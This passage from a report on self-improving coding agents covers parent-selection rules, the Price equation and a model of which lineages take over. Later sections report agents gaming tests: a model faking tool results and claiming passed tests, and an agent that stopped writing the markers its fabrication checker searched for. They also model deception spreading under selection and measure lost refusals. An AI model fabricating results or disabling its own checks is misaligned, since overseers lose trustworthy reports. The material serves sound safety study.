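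Stricter limits on losses can discard useful alternatives, as Wang, Wang and colleagues found when they replayed admission decisions on fixed pools of variants. To avoid this, *DarwinX* admits promising children on weak evidence and requires better evidence only before they can guide later rounds.

### Five variants and three survivors

An invented example shows how much can depend on the rule for choosing parents. An ancestor solves tasks 1, 2 and 3 from a set of ten. It has three children, V, X and Z, and two grandchildren, W and Y. Each variant has attempted every task once, and the operator can continue from only one of them.

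| Variant | Parent | Tasks solved | Score | Pass rate of its clade | Tasks lost from its parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | ancestor | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 60% | 40% | 1, 2 |
| W | V | 3, 4 | 20% | 20% | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| X | ancestor | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 50% | 45% | 1 |
| Y | X | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 40% | 40% | 6 |
| Z | ancestor | 1, 2, 3, 9 | 40% | 40% | none |

A rule that takes the highest score picks V. A rule that takes the highest clade pass rate picks X, because V's only child did badly and lowers V's clade pass rate to 40%. A rule that requires a net gain and allows no losses picks Z, the only variant that still solves everything its parent solved. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses partly at random, but late in a run, when its draws stay close to the pass rates, it would most likely pick X.

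If only V survives, no remaining agent can solve tasks 1, 2 and 9. If only Z survives, none can solve tasks 4 to 8. The test results alone can't determine which loss is worse, so the operator has to decide how much a high score today matters compared with likely progress later or continued success on tasks that agents can already solve.

An archive makes the choice of parents less final because the operator can return to a variant that lost. *HarnessBank* (2026) describes a system in which variants compete only with others that target the same kind of failure. The system keeps the best variant for each kind available for recombination.

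The best rule for choosing parents can also change during a run. *Organon* (2026) describes a system in which an agent rewrites this rule during the search. On one problem, six workers started before any child had been recorded, so a rule that favored the best parent without children sent five of seven attempts to the same parent. None of the five improved on it. In another run, the agent first gave up to 1.75 times the usual weight to candidates that differed structurally from the leader. It later dropped this bonus and gave the leader 2.5 times the usual weight, because only the leader's lineage was still improving.

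### Learning from other branches

A system can also vary whose experience informs the next edit. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's method for deciding whether to test or rewrite an agent, and which agent to pick. In the older system, each edit starts from one agent's failure at one task. The new system can also show an agent its own attempts at two tasks, which helps to distinguish a lasting weakness from a chance failure, or show it how a member of another lineage handled the same task. The agent writes its own version of whatever it finds useful, and no code moves between the lineages.

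Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a model in which an agent has many parts, some of them faulty, and each task requires several working parts. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts, one of which is faulty. An editor that picks one of the five at random has a one-in-five chance of finding the fault. If another agent's success on the same task rules out three of the sound parts, the chance rises to one in two.

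This comparison can change which lineage the child belongs to. If only one of the two agents solved the shared task, the program edits the one that failed, even if the selection rule had picked the successful one. The child then continues the failing agent's lineage.

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) selects parents in groups, with two per group in its experiments. The program ranks agents by their score multiplied by the square root of their novelty. An agent's novelty is its average distance from the four agents most similar to it, judged by which tasks they solve. An agent with a score of 40% and a novelty of 0.36 therefore ranks above one with a score of 50% and a novelty of 0.16 (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, against 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20). Both parents then receive each other's past code changes, an attempt at an unsolved task, and its log and result. Each parent edits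 its own code to produce a child, and working children enter the archive as in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

*The View from Nowhere* (Yan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes population-centered evolution, a method in which every tested variant supplies evidence but only some may become parents. For a given task, a program counts how often the population's attempts succeeded or failed. A language model then compares the attempts, describes a pattern, and suggests which of the parent's files to inspect.

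In one case, the population had made 17 attempts at a task from the web framework Django. Six solved it, ten submitted nothing, and one changed only the tests. Earlier variants had allowed more retries, but this didn't consistently help. Comparing the attempts suggested that the problem was in the code that ends an attempt, which never checked whether there was a solution to submit. The child received that check and a limited number of repair attempts.

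Each of the three systems did better than the one its developers compared it with:

| System | Baseline | SWE-bench Verified, system and baseline | Polyglot, system and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 78.3%, 73.3% | 93.2%, 77.9% |
| Group-Evolving Agents | a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine | 71.0%, 56.7% | 88.3%, 68.3% |
| Population-centered evolution | Group-Evolving Agents | 72.1%, 68.9% | 96.7%, 90.8% |

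Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the teams used different models and sets of tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine's lead on SWE-bench is three tasks out of 60. On Polyglot, a version of it without comparisons between lineages scored 74.6%, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine's 77.9%, even though this version could still compare an agent's attempts at different tasks. Results evidently vary a good deal between runs, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost kept them from repeating the experiments often.

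Group-Evolving Agents differs from its baseline in both how it chooses parents and what they share, so comparing the two systems' results can't separate the effects of these differences. The agents' code gives more direct evidence of the effect of sharing. Weng and colleagues identified nine tools that drove improvement. The best agent had eight of them and drew on 17 ancestors, while the baseline's best agent had five tools and drew on nine ancestors. The baseline's population had discovered the other four tools, but in branches that did not lead to its best agent. When the researchers planted bugs in an agent, repairs took an average of 1.4 rounds with a healthy partner's experience and 5 rounds without it.

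Population-centered evolution had the fairest test because Yan and colleagues gave it the same models, starting agent and parent-selection procedure as Group-Evolving Agents, so the two methods differed in the evidence behind each edit. They ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot. During the search, the worst run of population-centered evolution beat the best run of Group-Evolving Agents on both benchmarks. The method also used 36% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot.

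They also compared the share of tasks that at least one variant solved with the share that the best variant solved. With Group-Evolving Agents, the gap averaged 14.2 percentage points on SWE-bench and 14.4 on Polyglot. Population-centered evolution reduced it to 10.0 and 0.6. More records alone did not have this effect. The best Polyglot agent reached at most 93.3% when the editing agents received a separate summary of each variant, and at least 98.3% when they received a comparison across variants.

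### When traits cross between lineages

When branches share experience, a variant can influence the population without leaving any descendants. In a 20-generation Polyglot run of population-centered evolution, the best agents all came from one early lineage, but their edits could draw on evidence from the whole population, including what the other lineages had discovered.

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) followed individual tools across two lineages. The agents see no benchmark scores while they evolve, but they can read records of the edits made in both lineages. In one run, the first lineage added a text-search tool in generation 6, while the second added a tool for reading long records. In generation 7, each lineage adopted the other's tool. In another run, one lineage built a search tool that cut the middle out of long lines and could hide the text it had found. The other lineage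 repaired the tool a generation later, and the first then reproduced the fault and adopted the repair. The final agent's ancestry alone would not show where the repair came from.

Merging can also preserve parts of a variant that lost. In *HarnessCompass* (2026), two variants compete, and the system keeps the winner's edits unchanged and can add changes from the loser. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) choose no winner in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. Several children of one parent each try a different improvement. A language model inspects their code, decides which mechanisms work together, and rewrites those mechanisms as a single descendant. The system checks that this descendant runs but never scores it on benchmark tasks during evolution. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, the final agent scored 85.6%, up from 60.0%. The Darwin Gödel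 Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but they took 8.8 and 3.2 times as long, respectively.

Exchanges of ideas between lineages distort measures based on descent. The clade estimate scores an agent only by its own descendants' results. If an agent's work inspires a successful edit in another lineage, that lineage gets the credit. The Mendel Gödel Machine combines this estimate with comparisons between lineages, so a lineage that mostly supplies ideas to others can look unproductive and receive fewer children.

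Sharing experience between lineages also makes responsibility for a trait harder to trace. Liu and colleagues warn that a faulty or hostile edit can persist in later descendants. When lineages are separate, an operator can find the variant that introduced the edit and delete it with all its descendants. Shared experience may spread the fault to other lineages, and a search for identical code will miss it wherever an agent wrote its own version. The operator would need to know which records each agent had read before it made its changes. *SelfSearch* keeps its records outside the code that agents can edit, which made it possible to follow tools from one lineage to the other. Even complete records may not identify a single source, because an edit can rest on a pattern across 17 attempts by different variants. In that case, the people who designed the comparison share responsibility for what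 it produced.

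## What mathematics says about which lineages take over

When an operator gives the best variants the most descendants, whether the average variant improves depends on how strongly selection favors good variants and on how children differ from their parents. An equation by the geneticist George Price separates these two influences exactly, and a theorem by the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher covers the case where children don't differ from their parents. Self-modifying agents are far from that case, so Harris built a different model for them.

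### Selection and redesign

Take any measurable property of the variants, such as their test score or the length of their code, and call it z. The Price equation gives the change in its average from one generation to the next:

change in average z = Cov(f, z) / f̄ + E(f × Δz) / f̄

Here f is a variant's fitness and f̄ is the population's average fitness. The covariance, Cov(f, z), is positive when variants with more of the property tend to leave more descendants. Δz is the average value among a parent's children minus the parent's own value, and E is an average over all parents. The part with the covariance is the selection term. For self-modifying agents, the other part can be called the redesign term, although it covers every cause of change except selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, counts even lightning strikes among these causes.

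The property can be fitness itself. Suppose half of a population has fitness 3 and the other half has fitness 1, for an average of 2. The fitter half produces three quarters of the next generation. If all children are exact copies, the new average is 2.5. But if the fitter agents rewrite themselves badly, so that their children have an average fitness of 2, the new average is 1.75. Selection still raised the average by 0.5, but the bad rewrites lowered it by 0.75.

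When children are exact copies, the redesign term is zero and the covariance of fitness with itself is its variance. This gives a simple version of Fisher's theorem:

change in average fitness = Var(f) / f̄

A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. It rises until only the fittest of the original variants remain, then stops, because selection without redesign cannot produce better ones.

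Grafen (2020), in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*, points out that Fisher's theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that is due to natural selection. Readers have often taken it to mean that average fitness always increases. In 1930, Fisher gave both the theorem and a formula for the total change, which subtracts one term for a deteriorating environment and another for crowding. Biologists still disagree about whether the part due to selection is a meaningful quantity by itself.

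A trait can spread among agents too while a change in their environment makes it less valuable. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* splits the change in average fitness into changes in how common genes are and in what each gene contributes. Suppose a line editor adds 0.4 to an agent's fitness, and selection raises the share of agents that have one from 50% to 75%. If the operator meanwhile switches to tasks on which the editor adds only 0.2, its contribution to average fitness falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

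In biology the redesign term is usually small and negative, because most mutations have little effect and more are harmful than helpful. But it can still change the outcome. Harris illustrates this with a standard model in which fitness forms a hill around an ideal genotype and mutations scatter offspring at random. On a steep hill, most offspring land far below the top. With two traits affecting fitness, a population grows at 38% of the summit's rate if the typical mutation is as large as the hill's width, and at 90% if it is a tenth of the width. A population on a gentle hill can therefore outcompete one on a steep hill twice as high. This effect is called survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

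A self-modifying agent can replace its entire procedure in one generation, so its redesign term can be large in either direction. A good edit can raise average fitness much faster than selection alone would, but a bad one can undo many generations of selection, so Fisher's theorem doesn't guarantee that average fitness will rise. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run, almost half of the children failed to qualify for the archive.

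The Price equation still holds because it is an identity, true of any population with known parents and children. An operator with complete records could use it to calculate how much of last month's improvement came from selection and how much from better edits. The equation cannot predict next month's improvement without further assumptions about how agents rewrite themselves. Critics have called it a tautology for this reason. Frank agrees that it is one in the mathematical sense, but replies that any method given the same assumptions would face the same limit. Harris's model supplies the kind of further assumptions that prediction requires.

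### A tree of programs

The model starts from one program, the root of Harris's endlessly branching tree. The design matrix Q lists the probabilities of the branches. If program m produces a successor, Q_nm is the probability that the successor is program n. People control the fitness f_m, which is the computing power that m's descendants receive, but they don't control Q.

The amount of program n in the next generation is a sum over all its possible parents:

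y_n(t + 1) = sum over m of Q_nm × f_m × y_m(t)

If a program has fitness 3 and writes successor X two thirds of the time and successor Y one third of the time, each unit of it contributes two units of X and one of Y. A program that often crashes before it finishes a successor has lower fitness, and one that never finishes a successor has fitness zero.

Adding up all programs shows that the population grows in each generation by a factor equal to its average fitness. The same holds within a lineage. If Z(s) is the size of everything descended from one unit of a program after s generations, then Z(s) is the product of the lineage's average fitness in each generation so far. Harris defines the program's lineage exponent as the long-run growth factor per generation:

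g = limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows without end

This is a geometric mean, so bad generations count heavily. If a lineage's average fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5, the lineage doubles and then halves, so its exponent is 1, even though the ordinary average is 1.25. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clade metaproductivity is also based on an agent's descendants, but it measures the best descendant at the end of a limited budget, while the exponent measures the growth of the whole lineage over unlimited time.

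Some lineages never settle to one growth factor. If fitness is 1 for a while, then 2 for a much longer period, then 1 for a longer period still, and so on, the running geometric mean keeps swinging between 1 and 2. Harris therefore uses an upper and a lower exponent, the limits of these swings.

A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's lineage contains the descendant's. Suppose only a thousandth of a program's lineage passes through a certain grandchild, and the grandchild's own lineage then grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation. Allowing for a delay of two generations, the program's lineage is always at least a thousandth as large as the grandchild's would be if it started from a full unit. Neither the delay nor the factor of a thousand affects the long-run growth rate per generation, so the program's exponent is also at least 1.3. A child can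 still be much fitter than its parent, but the parent's exponent already includes any success the child has.

### When a lineage takes over or dies out

The takeover criterion divides all programs into two groups, S and T. If the lower exponent of S is greater than the upper exponent of T, S's share of the population approaches 100%. For example, if S grows by a factor of 1.3 per generation and T by a factor of 1.2, the ratio of T to S shrinks by about 8% each generation, so T's share eventually becomes negligible however large its initial lead.

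The extinction criterion compares a group with the whole population. A group dies out, meaning its share approaches zero, if its upper exponent is below the root's lower exponent. A group that matches the root's exponent can still die out. Harris gives the example of one line with constant fitness 1 and another whose fitness is 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Both have an exponent of 1, but the second line's early deficits accumulate and its share falls to zero.

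If growth rates keep fluctuating, S may exceed T only in its best periods. Harris proves that S then repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to taking over, but T may recover in between.

One of Harris's examples shows how severe this process can be. The root has fitness 1 and writes two equally likely children, one with fitness 1.5 and one with fitness 0.5. In later generations the steps up and down are a quarter, an eighth, and so on. A program that has taken every step up has an exponent of 2. A single step down in the first generation reduces the exponent to 1, and one in the second reduces it to 1.5, because the remaining steps are too small to make up the loss. After ten generations, only one of the 1,024 possible programs has a lineage that will not die out.

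### A lineage that starts badly

Suppose lines A and B start at the same size. A has a constant fitness of 1.2. B has a fitness of 0.9 for two generations, perhaps because it is replacing its old tools with better ones that don't work yet, and 1.3 from then on.

| Generation | Size of A | Size of B | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.44 | 0.81 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.78 | 42% |
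| 9 | 5.16 | 5.08 | 49.6% |
| 10 | 6.19 | 6.61 | 52% |
| 30 | 237 | 1,256 | 84% |

B's exponent is 1.3 and A's is 1.2, so B takes over. The two bad generations delay this but do not affect the exponents.

A judge who compared the sizes of the two lines at generation 5 would discard B, even though B would have been more than five times as large as A by generation 30. A judge who compared average growth so far would make the same mistake, since A has grown by 20% per generation and B by only 12%. But a judge who compared the fitness of the programs alive at generation 5 would keep B, whose fitness is 1.3 against A's 1.2. At generation 1, B's fitness was still 0.9, so this comparison would also have led the judge to discard B. To keep B at that point, the judge would have needed to know what its descendants would be like.

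Something similar happened in a population of bacteria. For *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived a frozen sample from generation 500 of a long-running experiment and picked two clones from the line that later took over and two from lines that later went extinct. The eventual winners were then 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had persisted, the winners would have died out within about 350 generations.

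To check whether the winners had just been lucky, the researchers restarted evolution ten times from each of the four clones. After 883 generations, the winners' descendants were on average 2.1% fitter than the losers', though not all of them could beat every rival. The losers had probably closed off a path to further improvement. Changes to the gene spoT arose in 6 of the 20 populations started from winners and in none of the 20 started from losers. When the researchers inserted one such change directly, it greatly helped a winning clone but had no significant effect on a losing one.

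Such comebacks may be uncommon when early gaps are wide. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) mixed more than 300 yeast strains and let them compete for up to about 720 generations, with 20 repetitions in each of several environments. Every strain that made up at least 1% of a population at the end had been among the top 5% in initial fitness. Within that top group, the winner sometimes differed from one repetition to the next, so initial fitness did not reliably predict which of the best strains would win.

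An operator could conclude from the yeast results that it is fairly safe to discard variants far behind the leaders, and risky to choose among the leaders early. But yeast improves through random mutations, whereas a single good edit to an agent's code may close a gap that would take yeast hundreds of generations to close. The yeast results could therefore make early selection look safer than it is for agents.

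Selection can also favor the ability to adapt. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a 2025 experiment by Barnett and colleagues, who forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to alternate between two ecological states. One lineage evolved a stretch of DNA that mutated very easily and worked as a switch, so its descendants could change state quickly. In Harris's terms, such a lineage gains through its Q, the kinds of descendants it tends to produce, even if its present members are no fitter than their rivals.

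### Why fitness can fall, and what frozen copies add

In Harris's model, average fitness can fall to zero. The simplest case is a tree without branches, in which each program writes exactly one successor, half as fit as itself. Selection can't stop the decline because there is only one lineage. The general model allows even an advanced program to write a worse one, and line B shows that a temporary decline can be necessary for later success.

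A mild remedy is to require every program to have at least a fixed chance, η, of producing a child no less fit than itself. An operator could arrange this by letting each program propose itself as one of its successors. Harris proves that the long-run geometric mean of average fitness is then at least η times f*, where f* is the upper limit of the fitness that programs in the tree can reach. This guarantee is weak because the floor can be far below f* (0.2 when η is 0.1 and f* is 2) and average fitness may keep oscillating.

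A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a frozen copy of itself, which has the same fitness and produces only further frozen copies. If fitness also has an upper bound, average fitness converges to f*, and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

The proof compares growth rates. In the example with η = 0.1 and f* = 2, there is at least one line of frozen copies with a fitness above 1.9, and it grows by a factor of more than 1.9 per generation. The rest of the population cannot grow that fast. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less add at most 1.9 units each per generation. For any fitter program that is not yet frozen, at least a tenth of the offspring join the frozen group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 units per generation to the rest. By the takeover criterion, the frozen copies with a fitness above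 1.9 take over. The same argument works for any other threshold below 2.

Frozen copies therefore eventually make up nearly the whole population. An operator who followed this scheme would get programs with high fitness, but almost all of them would have stopped redesigning themselves.

The archives in existing systems serve a related purpose, since they keep an old variant available when its children turn out worse. They do not meet the condition exactly, because an archived agent produces altered children rather than copies.

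The theorem also sets no limit on how long a takeover can take. Suppose frozen copies with fitness 2 start as one part in a trillion of a population that otherwise grows by a factor of 1.9 each generation. They would need about 540 generations to catch up, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine's main run lasted 80 rounds. An operator with a limited budget could stop long before the best reachable program made up a noticeable share of the population.

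The upper bound on fitness matters because it prevents newcomers from outgrowing the frozen copies by ever larger factors. Harris constructs a case without the bound, in which each generation contains one new program so fit that its offspring outnumber everything that came before. Of those offspring, 10% are frozen copies, 1% are the next, even fitter program, and the remaining 89% have zero fitness. Average fitness then grows without limit, yet in every generation nearly 89% of the population cannot produce descendants. Harris proves that without a bound, average fitness must reach arbitrarily high values again and again, but leaves open whether it can also keep dropping back to low ones.

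People choose f, so they can impose a bound. For example, they could allocate computing power according to a test score that cannot exceed 100%, or limit how much any program's descendants receive.

### When high fitness benefits people

Harris connects fitness with human benefit by treating the benefit from each program as partly unpredictable and working with μ(f), the average benefit from programs with fitness f. Harris assumes that the population's benefit is the sum of its members' benefits. If μ is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, and the conditions for convergence hold, the expected benefit approaches μ(f*), the average benefit at the highest reachable fitness.

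The expected benefit may converge to a low value. Suppose agents that solve 80% of the test tasks each provide 10 units of benefit to their users, while agents that solve 98% are so specialized that they provide only 4. Selection then moves the population toward the less useful agents. This can happen even if fitness and benefit are positively correlated in the current population, because the relation may reverse at fitness levels no agent has reached yet.

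*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) addresses the related problem of whether good results on a sample of cases carry over to new ones. A learner chooses among the rules it can represent. If this set is limited and the sample is large, a rule that does well on the sample should do about as well on new cases of the same kind. But an agent that modifies itself can enlarge the set. The paper proves that the guarantee holds under self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of everything the agent's modifications can reach. Capacity is roughly the variety of patterns that the rules can fit. The paper proposes accepting a modification only if it passes a test on separate data and stays within that limit.

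Harris's tree has no limit on how complex programs can become, so in general this guarantee does not cover it. Agents without the guarantee may still do well on new cases, since the result concerns what holds for every possible source of data, including very unfavorable ones. The guarantee also assumes that the source stays the same, but real users' tasks change.

The convergence result fails when a single bad variant can cause a catastrophe. Harris models this by giving a program with zero fitness a benefit of minus infinity. The expected benefit is then minus infinity as long as such programs have any chance of appearing, however rare they become. Large finite losses can also outweigh the benefits of ordinary variants. If ordinary variants are worth 1 unit each and one in a million causes a loss of 10 million units, the average variant does about 9 units of harm.

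This kind of risk depends on whether a catastrophic variant ever runs, not on the share of variants that are bad. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of producing a catastrophic variant, there is about a 63% chance that at least one appears within 1,000 generations, even if selection eliminates every bad lineage immediately. Selection acts only after a variant has run, so an operator would need to examine variants before running them, or run them where they can do no damage. Harris's example is favorable in that its dangerous programs leave no descendants. If a dangerous variant scored well, selection would spread it.

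### What the model leaves out

Harris treats a population as a quantity that can be divided without limit, so a lineage with a millionth of the total can always recover. Real populations consist of whole agents, so a small lineage can disappear by chance. In a population of 100 where each new member's parent is drawn at random, a lineage with one member has a 37% chance of leaving no descendants in the next generation.

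In *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability*, Palmer and Feldman (2012) simulated seven lineages that differed only in their mutation rates. All began poorly adapted, and those with high rates adapted first. In an infinite population, the lineages with low rates later overtook them because they suffered fewer harmful mutations. In a population of 100,000, the two lineages with the lowest rates almost always went extinct within about 200 generations, before this advantage could take effect, and a lineage with an intermediate rate won. Palmer and Feldman therefore measure a lineage's chance of surviving for a given number of generations as well as its expected growth. Populations of a few dozen AI agents are much smaller than any of these simulated populations, so early losses should matter even more.

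The tree also rules out merging, since every program has exactly one parent, but several existing systems combine edits from different branches. In a biological parallel, *Recombination Speeds Adaptation by Reducing Competition between Beneficial Mutations* reports that exchanging genes helps *E. coli* adapt faster. If line A could adopt B's new tools before the judge discards B at generation 5, most of what made B valuable would survive.

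Merging would also make the lineage exponent hard to define, because a program's long-run growth would depend on which programs its descendants merged with. Palmer and Feldman exclude merging from their definition of a lineage because a line that contributed almost nothing to a merged descendant could otherwise be credited with all of that descendant's success. The Price equation handles merging better because it allows a child to have several parents and assigns each a fraction of the child, but someone still has to choose the fractions.

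Communication causes a similar problem, because Harris assumes that what a program writes depends only on that program, not on which others exist. When agents read the records of other lineages, as in Group-Evolving Agents, their descendants depend on the rest of the population. The leading lineage may therefore grow more slowly once the operator deletes a weaker one whose ideas it was using, and growth rates measured while both exist would not predict this.

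The selection rules in existing systems don't quite fit the model either. Harris gives each program a fixed fitness, but in the Darwin Gödel Machine and HyperAgents, an agent's chance of becoming a parent also depends on its earlier children and its competitors.

People also change their tests. A change planned in advance can fit into Harris's model, because each program appears in only one generation and different generations can have different standards. But even a planned change breaks η-locking, which requires frozen copies to keep the same fitness forever. If an operator replaces a benchmark because agents have nearly solved it, frozen copies that did well on the old one may do badly on the new one. The proof that fitness converges to its maximum then no longer applies.

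The model does not cover changes made in response to the agents, or agents that change their behavior in response to the people who select them. Harris includes deception only as an inherited trait that adds a fixed amount to fitness, so selection increases it along with capability. The fitness of an agent that behaved well only when it recognized a test would depend on what its evaluators did, and evaluators who noticed would change their tests.

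## What selection favours when the test is imperfect

When test scores determine which agents reproduce, any inherited trait that raises the score spreads, whether or not it makes an agent more useful. Suppose a tenth of a population has a trick that inflates test scores, and these agents have 1.5 times as many children as the others. If the children inherit the trick, 14% of the next generation has it, and after ten generations 86% does. A real skill that gave the same advantage would spread at the same rate.

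Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) observe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that evolution often finds a loophole in a measure more easily than the result the experimenter wanted.

### An agent that removed the evidence

Zhang and colleagues saw this happen in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. When given very long inputs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and result instead of running the tool. In one case it reported that six tests had passed although it had run none. The researchers used selection to look for agents that prevented such fabrications.

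The agents' code placed markers in the log whenever a tool ran. A checking program searched the model's own text for copies of these markers, because a copy meant the model had imitated a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. For each task, it could earn up to 1 point for a log without imitations and, once it had achieved that, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model.

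In a run of 150 rounds, one agent averaged 1.67 points without cheating. Its lineage had improved the logging and added code that removed tool calls that had never taken place. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. Its code had stopped writing the markers that the checking program looked for, despite an instruction not to change them, so the model could still invent results without being detected. This was visible in the recorded code change but not in the score. A rule that returned the top scorer would have chosen this agent over the honest one.

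The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and they report that gaming was more frequent when agents could read it. An agent could still defeat the check without seeing it, because the check relied on markers that came from code the agents could edit. This was one run on three tasks, so it can't show how common such tricks are.

### Precedents from digital evolution

Systems without a language model can also game a test. Lehman and colleagues collected 32 first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve simple programs and simulated creatures. In 1994 Karl Sims selected simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping that they would evolve ways to walk. Instead they evolved tall, rigid bodies that gained speed by falling over.

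GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs, gives more offspring to variants that pass more tests. When researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, the tests compared each variant's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and every variant then got a perfect score. A single variant that exploits a flaw in the tests can therefore make the scores useless for selecting among the whole population.

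The worst solution can even receive the best score. Robert Feldt evolved software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Some variants applied a force so large that the simulator could not store the number and recorded it as zero. The simulator then calculated that the landing put almost no strain on the aircraft or pilot.

Charles Ofria's experiment comes closest to deception. He wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving faster replication. Whenever a program mutated, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved that "played dead" by not replicating when they received those inputs, but replicated quickly everywhere else.

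Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Certain tasks sped up replication, and programs evolved that performed them only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster than its ancestors. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in the normal environment and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

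These programs were too simple to have intentions. The test removed programs that were fast while being tested, so those that benefited most were slow during the test and fast outside it. The collection can't show how often selection goes wrong in this way, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose the best of 90 submissions.

### When deception adds to fitness

Harris adds deception to the tree model by giving each program two inherited features, a capability c and a deception strategy d. Fitness is the sum of what they contribute:

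f = f_C(c) + f_D(d)

Harris assumes that any capability can occur with any deception strategy, and that neither feature affects how the other changes in the next generation. Harris also assumes η-locking and an upper bound on fitness, as in the convergence theorem. The population's average contributions from capability and from deception then each converge to their highest reachable value.

The best value of one feature can occur with the best value of the other, so the highest reachable fitness is the sum of the two features' highest contributions. Average fitness converges to that sum. Neither feature's average contribution can exceed its own maximum, so neither can make up for a shortfall in the other, and both must converge to their maximums.

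A numerical case shows how this works. Suppose fitness depends on human judges, and deception makes them overrate an agent by 0.5.

| Agent | From capability | From deception | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and honest | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Weak and deceptive | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Capable and honest | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Capable and deceptive | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

The judges give a weak, deceptive agent as many descendants as a capable, honest one. If a population starts with 99% frozen copies of the capable, honest agent and 1% frozen copies of the capable, deceptive one, the deceptive copies equal the honest ones in number after 16 generations and make up 98% of the population after 30.

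The result does not depend much on adding the two contributions. If deception multiplied the credit for capability, the agent with the most of both would still have the highest fitness. But other ways of combining them can weaken selection for deception. Suppose an agent passes every task it solves and fools the judge on half of the tasks it fails. An agent that solves 20% of the tasks then passes 60%, three times as many as an equally capable honest agent. An agent that solves 90% passes 95%, only 6% more than its honest equivalent. Under this rule, tests that are too hard for the agents favour deception most.

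Independence is a stronger assumption, and it probably fails in practice. The skills that help an agent solve difficult tasks may also help it mislead judges, in which case deception would rise along with capability. Or deception may reduce an agent's capability, for example because keeping up a false account uses time and memory. If deceiving reduced the contribution from capability by 0.6 in the table, the capable, deceptive agent would have a fitness of 1.4, and the honest one would win. If the reduction were only 0.3, the deceptive agent would win with a fitness of 1.7, and the population would become less capable than an honest one.

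Punishment can lower the fitness of deceptive agents. If the judges catch deceptive agents with probability p and allow those they catch no descendants, the capable, deceptive agent's expected fitness is 2.0 × (1 − p). This falls below 1.5 once p exceeds 25%. The judges would have to keep p above 25%, even though removing the deceivers they catch favors the ones they miss.

### Measured losses of safety

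Experiments on current agents mostly measure whether agents that change themselves to do better at tasks become less safe, which is a milder problem than deception. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested changes to the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the fixed sequence of steps the agent follows).

For the memory test, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on SWE-bench tasks for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. For the workflow test, a system called AFlow spent 20 rounds searching for workflows that helped the model Qwen2.5-72B solve more programming problems, and the researchers took the best one. They then gave both agents harmful coding requests. As a simple remedy, they also tried adding an instruction to treat memories only as references or, for the workflow, to pay attention to safety.

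| Agent | Measure | Before | After | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused harmful requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused harmful requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result is the most directly relevant to selection, because AFlow chose among variants by their scores. The winning workflow, which looked harmless, generated three answers to each request and combined them in a final step that tended to favor the more detailed answer. That may well help with programming problems, but when the request was for malicious software, the more detailed answer was also more harmful.

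The other tests concern what a single agent accumulates, which is closer to learning than to evolution. All the models that trained on data they had generated themselves became less safe. When agents made tools for one task and reused them in a riskier one, the result was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average across eight models, though this is a rate of unsafe behavior, not a measured decline in safety. These results matter for lineages because tools, memories and weights can all pass to descendants, and a selection rule that counts only solved tasks does not select against the unsafe ones.

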